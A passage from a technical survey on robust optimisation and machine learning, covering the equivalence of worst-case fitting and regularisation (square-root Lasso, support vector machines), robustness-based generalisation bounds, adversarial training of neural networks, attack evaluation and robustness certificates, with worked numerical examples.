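The problem on the right is known as the square-root Lasso. The Lasso itself squares the length of the residuals and leaves the penalty as it is. Squaring the worst case does not produce the Lasso either. In the example, $5.3^2 = 25 + 3 + 0.09$, and in general the square is

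$$\|z\|_2^2 + 2\rho\,\|z\|_2\|w\|_1 + \rho^2\|w\|_1^2,$$

where the middle term depends on the residuals as well as the weights.

The square-root Lasso and the Lasso still produce the same family of solutions. When the residual vector $z$ is not zero, the gradient of $\|z\|_2^2$ is $2\|z\|_2$ times the gradient of $\|z\|_2$. A solution of the square-root Lasso with radius $\rho$ and residual vector $z$ therefore also solves the Lasso with penalty coefficient $2\rho\|z\|_2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, this coefficient is 1 if $\|z\|_2 = 5$ and 10 if $\|z\|_2 = 50$.

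Bertsimas and Copenhaver treat the difference as a technicality, and for most purposes it is one. It matters to an analyst who knows the accuracy of the meter and wants to derive the penalty from it. In the square-root Lasso the coefficient is the radius, but in the Lasso the matching coefficient depends on how well the model fits. (An exact equivalence for the squared loss also exists, but Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that it needs more complicated uncertainty sets.)

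Ridge regression has a simpler link to measurement error, through an average. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* replaces the worst case with an average over the whole uncertainty set and, according to its abstract, recovers ridge regression exactly. A short calculation shows why this is plausible. If the entries of $\Delta$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

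$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z + \Delta w\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 + N\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2,$$

because the cross terms average to zero. So a penalty on the weights can come from preparing for typical errors as well as from preparing for the worst one, and its presence alone does not show which of the two a method is doing.

### When no penalty gives the same answer

The exact identity holds only if the shape of the uncertainty set is compatible with the norm used for the residuals. It fails under the natural choice of measuring the residuals by Euclidean length and letting each reading be off by up to $\rho$. With weights $(1,\ 2)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, each patient's residual can grow by 0.3. Residuals of $(3,\ 4)$, with length 5, become $(3.3,\ 4.3)$, with length 5.420. Residuals of $(5,\ 0)$ also have length 5 but become $(5.3,\ 0.3)$, with length 5.308. The length increases by 0.420 in the first case and 0.308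 in the second with the same weights, so no penalty that depends only on the weights can equal both increases.

What remains is a pair of bounds. For $N$ patients, the worst case lies between

$$\|z\|_2 + \rho\|w\|_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \|z\|_2 + \sqrt{N}\,\rho\|w\|_1.$$

For two patients these bounds are 5.3 and 5.424, which are close enough for most uses, but for 10,000 patients the upper penalty is 100 times the lower one.

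The identity holds again if the model minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. The worst case for $(3,\ 4)$ is then $3.3 + 4.3 = 7.6$, which is the nominal 7 plus 0.3 for each patient, and the increase is the same for any residuals. The following table gives four of the cases that Bertsimas and Copenhaver cover.

| Measure of the residuals | Limit on the errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Each feature's errors have length up to $\rho$ | $\|z\|_2 + \rho\|w\|_1$ |
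| Euclidean length | All errors together have length up to $\rho$ | $\|z\|_2 + \rho\|w\|_2$ |
| Sum of absolute values | Each reading off by up to $\rho$ | $\|z\|_1 + N\rho\|w\|_1$ |
| Euclidean length | Each reading off by up to $\rho$ | No exact penalty |

When the identity does not hold, tuning the penalty coefficient may not recover the robust weights. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that, for some data sets, the robust solution differs from the regularised one at every positive value of the coefficient, when the penalty is the one from their upper bound. When the identity does hold, an analyst who already uses the right penalty gets the same model from worst-case fitting and gains only a new interpretation of the coefficient.

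### The theorem for support vector machines

Classification needs a separate argument, because the hinge loss is flat for patients well on the correct side of the boundary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give the best-known version. They let each patient's readings contain an error $\delta_i$ and limit the total size of the errors across the training set. If no linear classifier puts every training patient on the correct side, then

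$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\| \le \rho}\ \sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i\,s(x_i - \delta_i)\big) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\ \rho\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i\,s(x_i)\big).$$

The left side describes a classifier trained without a penalty on the most damaging data within the limit, and the right side describes a support vector machine with a norm penalty. The common version squares the norm, which, as with the Lasso, changes the meaning of the coefficient but not the family of solutions.

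The proof again gives an upper bound and a case that reaches it. An error $\delta_i$ can raise patient $i$'s loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so errors with a total size of $\rho$ can raise the summed loss by at most $\rho\|w\|_*$. To reach this bound, the opponent needs a patient whose loss rises by as much as their score worsens. Any patient who is not on the correct side of the classifier meets this condition, and every choice of weights leaves at least one such patient because no linear classifier separates the data. By putting the whole error on that patient, the opponent can raise the summed loss by exactly $\rho\|w\|_*$.

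The result requires the shared total. Suppose three patients have $y\,s(x)$ values of 1.5, 0.4 and $-0.5$ under the weights $(2,\ -1)$ from the previous section. These weights have Euclidean length $\sqrt5$, so an error of length 0.2 can lower any of the three values by $0.2\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$.

| Patient | $y\,s(x)$ | Nominal loss | Errors total 0.2 | Errors up to 0.2 for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
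| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.047 |
| C | $-0.5$ | 1.5 | 1.947 | 1.947 |
| Sum | | 2.1 | 2.547 | 2.994 |

If the patients share a limit on total error, the opponent can do the most damage by putting all of it on either B or C, which raises the sum of hinge losses by 0.447. If each patient has a separate limit, the sum rises by twice as much, because the losses for B and C both increase while A's margin is still large enough to keep its loss at zero. With other weights, the error could increase the loss for only one patient or for all three. The increase under separate limits is therefore not a fixed multiple of $\|w\|_*$, and the robust problem does not reduce to a support vector machine with a plain norm penalty.

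Separate allowances are also far more cautious. Xu and colleagues point out that, to cover every case allowed by a shared total of $\rho$, separate allowances must give each patient the full $\rho$. With 1,000 patients and a shared total of 0.2, the separate allowances therefore permit errors that add up to 200. They use this to explain an earlier experimental finding that an ordinary regularised classifier often does better than one with separate allowances when the errors are neutral noise. Such noise rarely pushes every patient in the harmful direction at once. The faulty glucose meter, however, shifts every reading by the same amount. A shared total of 0.2 spread over 1,000 patients covers an average error of only 0.0002, so it would not protect against a meter that reads 0.2 high for everyone.

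### Separable data

The result can fail without the condition on the data. Suppose there is one feature and two patients, a diabetic patient at $+1$ and a healthy one at $-1$, with no constant term and a total error of at most 0.2 shared between them. A weight of 1.25 gives both patients a margin of 1.25. The worst error lowers one of these margins to exactly 1, so the worst-case loss is zero, as it is for any larger weight. The regularised problem instead minimises $0.2\,|w| + 2\max(0,\ 1 - w)$, and its only solution is $w = 1$. At that weight both margins are exactly 1 before any error, and an error of 0.2 causes a loss of 0.2, so the two problems have no solution in common.

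For separable data, which arise in many modern uses of the method, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With no more patients than features, some linear classifier will nearly always separate the training data. Many kernels also make the data separable. Kernels let a support vector machine draw curved boundaries by fitting a linear classifier to transformed inputs, and Xu and colleagues note that the popular Gaussian kernel always makes the training data separable. The exact equivalence therefore holds mainly for problems with many patients, few features and overlapping classes. For other problems, the penalty gives more protection than the stated radius requires.

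### Choosing the penalty from the errors

Where the equivalence holds, an analyst can choose the penalty from knowledge of the measurements instead of by trial and error. Xu and colleagues describe several ways to do this. If the analyst can simulate the errors, they can set the coefficient to the 95th percentile of the errors' total size. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the true training loss with 95% probability. If the analyst has a probability distribution for the total size and wants the average worst case, the right coefficient is the mean of that distribution, because the penalty is linear in the total size.

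Another suggestion, which needs no outside information about the errors, is to split the training set into two equal halves and treat one as a disturbed copy of the other. The differences between the halves show the size and direction of the variation. A plain Euclidean penalty assumes that errors are equally likely to be large in every direction. If blood pressure readings vary much more than glucose readings, the uncertainty set should be longer in the blood pressure direction, and the matching penalty is then heavier on the weight for blood pressure.

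Other routes lead to the same penalties, including sets of probability distributions defined by the Wasserstein distance, which a later section covers.

### Does robustness explain generalisation?

A model generalises if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. Regularisation is conventionally thought to help because small weights limit how complicated the fitted model can be, which leaves less room to match accidents of the sample. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to robustness instead. They prove that support vector machines are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows, using robustness where earlier proofs used measures of complexity. In their view, this establishes "robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well".

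The argument runs as follows.

1. Almost every test patient lies within a short distance $c$ of a training patient with the same label, and one can form these pairs without using anyone twice.
2. The test set is therefore a perturbed copy of the training set, with an average perturbation of at most $c$, apart from a small share $\gamma$ of unpaired patients.
3. A perturbation of length $c$ raises a patient's hinge loss by at most $c\|w\|_2$.
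4. So the test error is at most the average training loss, plus $c\|w\|_2$, plus $\gamma$.

The conclusion needs only an upper bound on the loss, so it does not require the data to be non-separable. Written out, it is

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i\,s(x_i)\big) + c\,\|w\|_2 + \gamma.$$

The formula applies to any linear classifier, and regularisation matters because it keeps $\|w\|_2$ small. Suppose the average training loss is 0.15, $\|w\|_2$ is 2.2, the distance is 0.1 and 5% of test patients remain unpaired. The bound on the error rate is then $0.15 + 2.2 \times 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.42$, which is valid but not much below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

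The step from distance to loss is valid for linear classifiers because it restates the dual-norm calculation. It can fail for kernels because the penalty limits the effect of errors in the transformed inputs, and the transformation may turn a tiny change in the original readings into a large one. Xu and colleagues give the extreme example of a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Under this kernel, any two different patients are $\sqrt2$ apart, however similar their readings. The classifier can fit the training data arbitrarily closely, but it makes the same prediction for every new patient, and its test error stays at 50% no matter how large the training set is.

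This example supports the claim that robustness to changes in the original readings matters, but it does not show that robustness is a better explanation than complexity, which also accounts for the failure. With equal numbers of patients in each class, the weight vector needs a length of $\sqrt N$ to give all $N$ patients a margin of 1 under this kernel, and because that length grows with the training set, the weights never count as small.

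The most demanding premise is that test patients can be paired with training patients. The proof establishes this by assuming that both groups are drawn independently from the same distribution, which would be false if the test patients came from a new hospital with older patients. One can instead assume that the total perturbation stays below some limit. The rest of the argument then holds without random sampling, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage over the conventional theory. But this requires knowing the limit, which cannot be determined from the training data alone.

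Even with identical distributions, the number of features causes severe trouble. To find pairs, the proof divides the space of readings into cells with sides of $c/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. Two patients in the same cell are then at most $c$ apart. When there are enough patients, the training and test sets put similar numbers in each cell, and nearly everyone has a partner. If $T$ is the number of cells, counting each one once per label, the proof gives

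$$\Pr(\gamma \ge \lambda) \;\le\; 2^{\,T+1}\,e^{-N\lambda^2/8}.$$

The right-hand side falls below 1 only when $N$ exceeds $8(T+1)\ln 2/\lambda^2$. For features between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.1 and an unpaired share of 10%, the requirements are these:

| Features | Divisions per feature | Cells, both labels | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 450 | about 250,000 |
| 10 | 32 | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ | about $10^{18}$ |
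| 100 | 100 | $2 \times 10^{200}$ | about $10^{203}$ |

A quarter of a million patients is a lot for a two-feature classifier, and the other two figures are out of reach. The figures are this large partly because the proof has to cover every possible distribution. Real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so most cells are empty. But a more careful count of cells would not save the argument when features vary independently. Two patients drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional cube are typically about 4.1 apart, and hardly any pair is within 0.1. Raising $c$ to 4 would produce pairs, but the penalty term would then be $4\|w\|_2$, which exceeds 1 unless the weights are very small.

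These numbers don't affect the consistency result, because it concerns the limit of infinite data. The distance $c$ has to shrink to zero as the training set grows, but slowly enough that the pairing still works. In the proof's example schedule, $c$ is never below $N^{-1/8}$, which is still 0.1 at 100 million patients.

The proof shows that robustness is enough for good generalisation given enough data, but not that it is why regularised classifiers work on the data sets people have. Support vector machines often do well with thousands of features, where this bound is uninformative. The conventional theory's bounds for classifiers with small weights do not depend on the number of features, so it seems the better explanation there. The robust account is more convincing in low dimensions and when the test data are disturbed versions of the training data.

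If robustness is what makes classifiers generalise, a classifier trained to withstand noise should generalise without an explicit penalty. In the thesis *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ginodi (2010) trained such classifiers by replacing each training point with a cloud of Gaussian noise, letting an opponent choose the cloud's shape subject to a limit on its total variance, and minimising the expected hinge loss. They did as well as support vector machines, and slightly better in some cases. This fits the robust account, but it cannot show whether the classifiers generalise because they are robust or because their weights are small. Noise along the direction of the weights raises the expected loss more when the weights are large, so training against it also favours small weights.

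### Results on tabular data

Given the equivalence theorems, a regularised classifier is a fairer and more informative baseline for a robust classifier than an unpenalised one. Comparison with an unpenalised classifier partly measures the value of regularisation, which practitioners would use anyway.

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, ran both comparisons on 75 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine-learning researchers use for benchmarks. They built robust versions of support vector machines, logistic regression and decision trees, and a rule for predicting which data sets would benefit. Where the rule predicted a benefit, the average gains in accuracy on new data were:

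| Method | Gain over nominal fitting | Gain over the regularised version |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Logistic regression | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Decision tree | 1.3% | |

If both columns average over the same data sets, regularisation alone would have given about 60% of the gain for support vector machines and 70% of the gain for logistic regression. The remaining gain of one or two percent is still worth having when the robust problem is no harder to solve. This extra gain is also consistent with the theory, in which separate allowances for each patient give a different model from a norm penalty. But these averages leave out the data sets where the rule predicted no benefit, so they overstate the gain an analyst should expect from using robust fitting on every data set.

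Decision trees have no weights for a norm to penalise. A tree sorts patients using tests such as whether glucose is above 0.6, so a small error matters only for patients close to a threshold. It can send them down a different branch. Worst-case training therefore favours thresholds with few patients nearby, which a penalty on the size of the tree would not do.

Uncertainty can also concern which patients end up in the training set. Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022), in *Stable Classification*, start from the observation that a hospital usually splits its records into a training part and a validation part, and that another split would have given another model. They choose the model whose loss is smallest on the hardest possible training subset of a given size $k$:

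$$\min_{m}\ \max_{z}\ \sum_{i=1}^N z_i\,\ell_i(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i = k,\quad z_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $\ell_i(m)$ is the loss of model $m$ on patient $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the patient is in the training subset. With ten patients and $k = 7$, the hardest subset leaves out the three patients with the smallest losses. The inner maximum has the same form as the budget of uncertainty in the previous section, with losses in place of the $c_j$ and $k$ in place of $\Gamma$, so the same duality step removes it.

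To measure stability, they drew 100 random resamples of the training data, fitted a model to each and recorded how much each test patient's predicted probability varied across the models. Across 30 data sets, the robust versions of four methods were more stable than the originals. The improvement extended to random forests, which already average many trees for stability. Accuracy improved only in some cases. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.3 is perfectly stable but useless, so stability is valuable mainly when accuracy holds up as well, for example in a hospital alarm that should not flag different patients each time someone retrains it.

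Training on the hardest subset has a drawback that the paper's stability measure would not reveal. A patient record with the wrong label will usually have a large loss, so the hardest subset tends to include it and drop easy, correctly labelled ones. Training then gives more weight to the mistake, whereas a robust statistician would want to give it less.

Worst-case fitting sometimes fails because the uncertainty set contains impossible values. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, consider quantities that are always positive, such as prices, power demand and many physical measurements. A large box or ellipsoid around a positive value will include negative ones. Suppose a machine makes about 5 units an hour and must make at least 10 in total. If the uncertainty set lets the rate fall by 6, it includes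 a rate of $-1$ units an hour, at which no running time satisfies the constraint. The robust problem then has no solution, because the constraint must hold even at this impossible rate.

Their remedy is to measure the ratio $r$ of the true value to the recorded one, and to limit

$$r - \ln r - 1 \le \tau.$$

The left side is zero when the ratio is 1 and grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero, so the true value stays positive however large $\tau$ is. With $\tau = 1$, the ratio can lie between about 0.16 and 3.15. The machine then makes at least 0.79 units an hour, so running it for 12.6 hours meets the target in every case. A solution therefore exists, but it takes more than six times the nominal two hours. When several values are uncertain, the set limits a norm of their combined deviations, and duality turns the robust problem into one that standard solvers can handle.

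Tanaka and colleagues tested the set on the operation of solar panels with batteries and on support vector machines, two applications where the standard sets can leave the robust problem without a solution. If a classifier must give every patient a margin of 1, no solution exists when the sets around a healthy and a diabetic patient overlap, because a reading in both sets would need a score of at least 1 and at most $-1$. The hinge loss avoids this contradiction by penalising violations instead of forbidding them, so an unrealistic set produces a poor classifier with no warning from the solver.

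## Adversarial robustness: a separate worst case for each input

When the support vector machine example gave each of three patients a separate error of up to 0.2, the robust problem no longer matched any plain norm penalty. Research on adversarial robustness also allows a separate error for each input, but in neural networks. It began with the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them even though it classifies the originals correctly.

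### Adversarial risk

The adversarial risk of a model $f_\theta$ is its expected loss after each input has moved to its worst point within a fixed radius:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum sits inside the expectation, so each input gets its own $\delta$. On a training set, the average of these separate maxima equals a single maximum over all the errors at once:

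$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta_1\|\le\rho,\,\ldots,\,\|\delta_N\|\le\rho}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big).$$

The uncertainty set is therefore a product of $N$ balls, one around each input, with no limit on the total.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts adversarial risk with a stricter measure, the loss on the single worst input that could ever occur. Computing that loss would require searching every possible input and knowing the right answer for each. Computing adversarial risk requires searching only near inputs whose labels are known, and assumes that the radius is small enough for the label to stay the same. Because adversarial risk is still an average, a model can score low on it and fail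 completely on a few patients.

### An attacker and an ignorant designer

Wald's rule treats the unknown as an opponent who moves second. That opponent is real for a malware detector but only a metaphor for a hospital with a glucose meter that may be inaccurate. The formula is the same in both cases, but the reasons for choosing a particular uncertainty set differ.

An attacker picks the worst point on purpose, so it does not matter how improbable that point would be by chance. Earlier, a reserve of 3 was nearly always enough for 100 independent errors of up to 0.1, because such errors mostly cancel. An attacker who controls all 100 can push them in the same direction, for a total of 10. The set should contain whatever the attacker can do and would want to do. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set to capture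 which images look alike to a person. They use a box, in which every pixel may change by up to a small fixed amount, and they note that better measures of similarity are needed. Such a box leaves out, for example, the stop-sign stickers that Anderson and colleagues present as an attack people can see but would ignore.

The hospital should choose its uncertainty set based on how its errors arise. Its one meter shifts every reading by the same amount $e$, so the relevant quantity is $\max_e \mathbb{E}[\ell]$. Adversarial risk over the same range is never smaller, because it lets the error differ between patients. A meter that reads high makes the classifier more likely to flag healthy patients and less likely to miss diabetic ones. Adversarial risk combines errors that raise healthy patients' readings with errors that lower diabetic patients' readings, which no single meter can produce. Minimising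 it protects the hospital, but also guards against combinations of errors that cannot happen.

Text needs a different kind of set because words are discrete and cannot be changed by adding a small number. To apply the same min-max training to a language model, a designer can list the permitted rewordings or use a ball around the vectors that represent words in the network. The second option allows gradient methods, but many points in the ball do not correspond to any sentence, and an ordinary paraphrase may lie outside it.

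### Training on the worst point found

Adversarial training tries to minimise adversarial risk by alternating between two searches. Mądry and colleagues' version follows these steps for each small batch of training inputs.

1. Start each input at a random point inside its box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
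3. If the point has left the box, move it back to the nearest point inside. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Hold the resulting errors $\delta_i$ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

In symbols, with step sizes $\eta$ and $\tau$ and with $\Pi$ for the move back into the box, the inner and outer steps are

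$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi\big[\delta_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs in the batch.

The sign comes from applying the dual-norm calculation for a box to a linear approximation of the loss. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) derives the corresponding steps for a ball and for a limit on the sum of the errors.

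The outer step treats the worst error as fixed, although it changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and $\delta_i$ is an exact maximiser, because the gradient at the maximiser then gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for a ReLU network with an approximate search, so they rely on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

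The inner search can only underestimate the worst case, because it finds some point in the box and the loss there is at most the maximum. The search can fail on the two-unit network from earlier, $f(x) = \max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x-1)$. With an input of 0.9 and a radius of 0.5, a search that starts below 1 moves down to 0.4 and misses the harmful input at 1.4. It has to start above 1 to find that input, and a random start does so only 40% of the time. Ten random starts would all miss it with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. In an image with thousands of features, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the worst input.

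### The first experiments

Shaham and colleagues were among the first to present adversarial training as robust optimisation, with one uncertainty set per training example. Their algorithm took a single inner step before each parameter update, which roughly doubled the training time. They tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network, built a set of altered test images, all of which it misclassified, and trained new networks with their method. The best new networks, which used the box, correctly classified 80% of the 1,203 altered digits and 65% of the 1,712 altered photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10.

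These altered images were built to fool the old network, so they were not the worst case for the new ones. Shaham and colleagues also generated fresh images against each new network, which again did better than the ordinary network, but this test used only a single gradient step. The 2015 paper reports 70% accuracy on images whose pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, could each change by 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that this result cannot be right. If each pixel can change by more than 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image one answer, so its true robust accuracy on ten roughly equal classes is at most about 10%.

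Mądry and colleagues used many inner steps instead of one. To check how consistent the search was, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much higher losses. The results are good evidence about gradient searches, but they cannot rule out a point with a much higher loss that such searches seldom reach.

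They allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 on MNIST and by 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The trained networks had these accuracies:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | | 45.8% |
| 40 steps, one start | 93.2% | |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | |

For comparison, an ordinary MNIST network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single step. The gain from adversarial training is therefore very large, even though the figures keep falling as the search gets stronger. (The loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs is the subject of a later section.)

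When the radius was large, networks trained on one-step errors learned to recognise only that kind of error and had no robustness against the longer search. Small networks trained against the longer search sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that the boundary has to bend around a whole box for each example, which requires a larger network.

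### What stronger tests did to the claims

Many researchers proposed defences that took less time or computation, but most seemed effective only because the tests were weak. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to a given search as the gap between its true adversarial risk and the risk found by that search. A defence can lower the measured risk by reducing the true risk or by increasing the obscurity. For example, adding a step with no useful gradient increases obscurity, because it defeats a gradient search but leaves every harmful input in place.

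To tell the two apart, they tested published defences with a search that does not need exact gradients. The first column of numbers shows their results from repeating the original tests.

| Defence | Data | Original type of test | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | under 47% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
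| Random transformations | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| Non-differentiable transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |

Only adversarial training kept most of its measured robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reported that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect. It attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating defences and gave advice on how to do it.

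*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which became a standard test. It combines several searches that need no manual tuning. The effect on adversarially trained networks was smaller but still large enough to change their ranking. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, directing one of the searches at specific wrong classes lowered the measured robust accuracy by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points. The network ranked first fell from 62.0% to 56.3%, and one that fell only from 60.6% to 59.5% took its place. The network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.3%, only slightly below its 45.8% in 2017.

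That durability is the main empirical argument for adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as one of the most effective methods, and reports that attacks tailored to a particular defence have defeated most of the alternatives. But its protection is specific to the perturbation set used in training. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that robustness drops sharply when the norm in the test differs from the norm in training.

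### Certificates

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate gives that proof for a single input by computing an upper bound on the worst-case loss, or a lower bound on the worst-case score. If the bound is on the safe side, no error within the radius can change the decision. The share of test inputs with a certificate is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any attack. If 40 inputs in 100 have certificates and an attack succeeds on 50, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 50%.

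Interval bounds are the simplest certificates. They give a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, computed one layer at a time. In a linear layer, the lower limit of an output uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

Take the two-unit network again, with an input of 0.9 and a radius of 0.3, so that $x$ lies between 0.6 and 1.2.

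- The first unit computes $h_1 = \max(0, x)$, which lies in $[0.6,\ 1.2]$.
- The second computes $h_2 = \max(0, x-1)$. Since $x - 1$ lies in $[-0.4,\ 0.2]$, $h_2$ lies in $[0,\ 0.2]$.
- The score is $h_1 - 4h_2$, so its lower bound is $0.6 - 4 \times 0.2 = -0.2$.

The bound is negative, so it gives no certificate, even though the true lowest score is 0.4, at $x = 1.2$. The bound is too low because the interval calculation combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x = 0.6$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x = 1.2$. This is the same error as ignoring links between constraints in a robust counterpart, and in a deep network it can grow with every layer.

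A convex relaxation keeps some of the link. It replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains it, here a triangle. For the second unit, the upper side of the triangle is the straight line between the two ends of the range, which gives $h_2 \le (x - 0.6)/3$. The first unit is always active, so $h_1 = x$, and

$$f(x) \;\ge\; x - \tfrac43(x - 0.6) \;=\; 0.8 - \tfrac{x}{3} \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

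This certifies the input. The bound equals the true minimum because this score is concave over the range, so its lowest value is at one end, where the line touches the graph. For larger networks, the bound is rarely exact. The next table gives the lowest score at three radii and the score that a gradient search starting from the recorded input would find.

| Radius | Interval bound | Convex relaxation | True lowest score | Gradient search |
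|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | $-0.2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | $-1.2$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.2$ | 0.4 |

The input is safe up to a radius of about 0.43, but interval bounds certify it only up to 0.26, so they fail to certify it at 0.3. At 0.5, the search wrongly suggests that the input is safe.

Interval bounds take only about twice the computation of an ordinary prediction, while relaxations take considerably more. A designer can also train on the bound itself, as Wong and Kolter did with theirs. Uesato and colleagues explain that training must then bring the relaxed worst case close to the true one. A loose bound can therefore still be useful if the network adapts to it, although this limits which networks training can find.

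Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, records the network's answers, and predicts the most common one. Suppose that answer has probability $p$ under the noise. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance $r$, the noise distribution moves with it, and the probability of the same answer can fall no lower than

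$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst possible network is one that divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The probability stays above one half, and the prediction stays the same, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is 0.64.

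This works for a network of any size, but it has three limitations. First, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier needs many evaluations for each prediction. Second, the certificate holds only with high probability, because $p$ has to be estimated from samples. If the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, so the certified radius is at most about $2.46\sigma$ however stable the network is. Third, the certificate covers a ball, while many attacks use a box. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corner of a box with a half-width of 8/255 is 1.74 from its centre. At $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying a ball that contains this box would require the same answer on more than 99.97% of noisy copies.

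### Putting a cap on the worst-case loss

Basic adversarial training never trains on unaltered inputs, so it gives no direct weight to ordinary accuracy. Many variants add the ordinary loss to the adversarial loss. *Generalist++* writes the general objective as the ordinary loss plus $\beta$ times the difference between the adversarial and ordinary losses. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training, $\beta = 1$ gives adversarial training, and $\beta = 1/2$ weights the two equally. The designer has to choose $\beta$ by trial and error, and its value has no meaning outside the particular problem.

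Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, state the requirement directly. Write $L_{\text{ord}}$ for the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss on altered inputs. They solve

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{ord}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \le c.$$

The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a term with an adjustable price $\mu \ge 0$:

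$$\Lambda(\theta, \mu) = L_{\text{ord}}(\theta) + \mu\,\big(L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - c\big).$$

The algorithm alternates between lowering $\Lambda$ over the parameters, with $\mu$ fixed, and updating the price:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - c)\big).$$

If the cap on the adversarial loss is 0.4, the loss is 0.9 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.05. It keeps rising until the loss reaches the cap, and falls if the loss drops below it. In practice, the multiplier changes once per pass through the training data.

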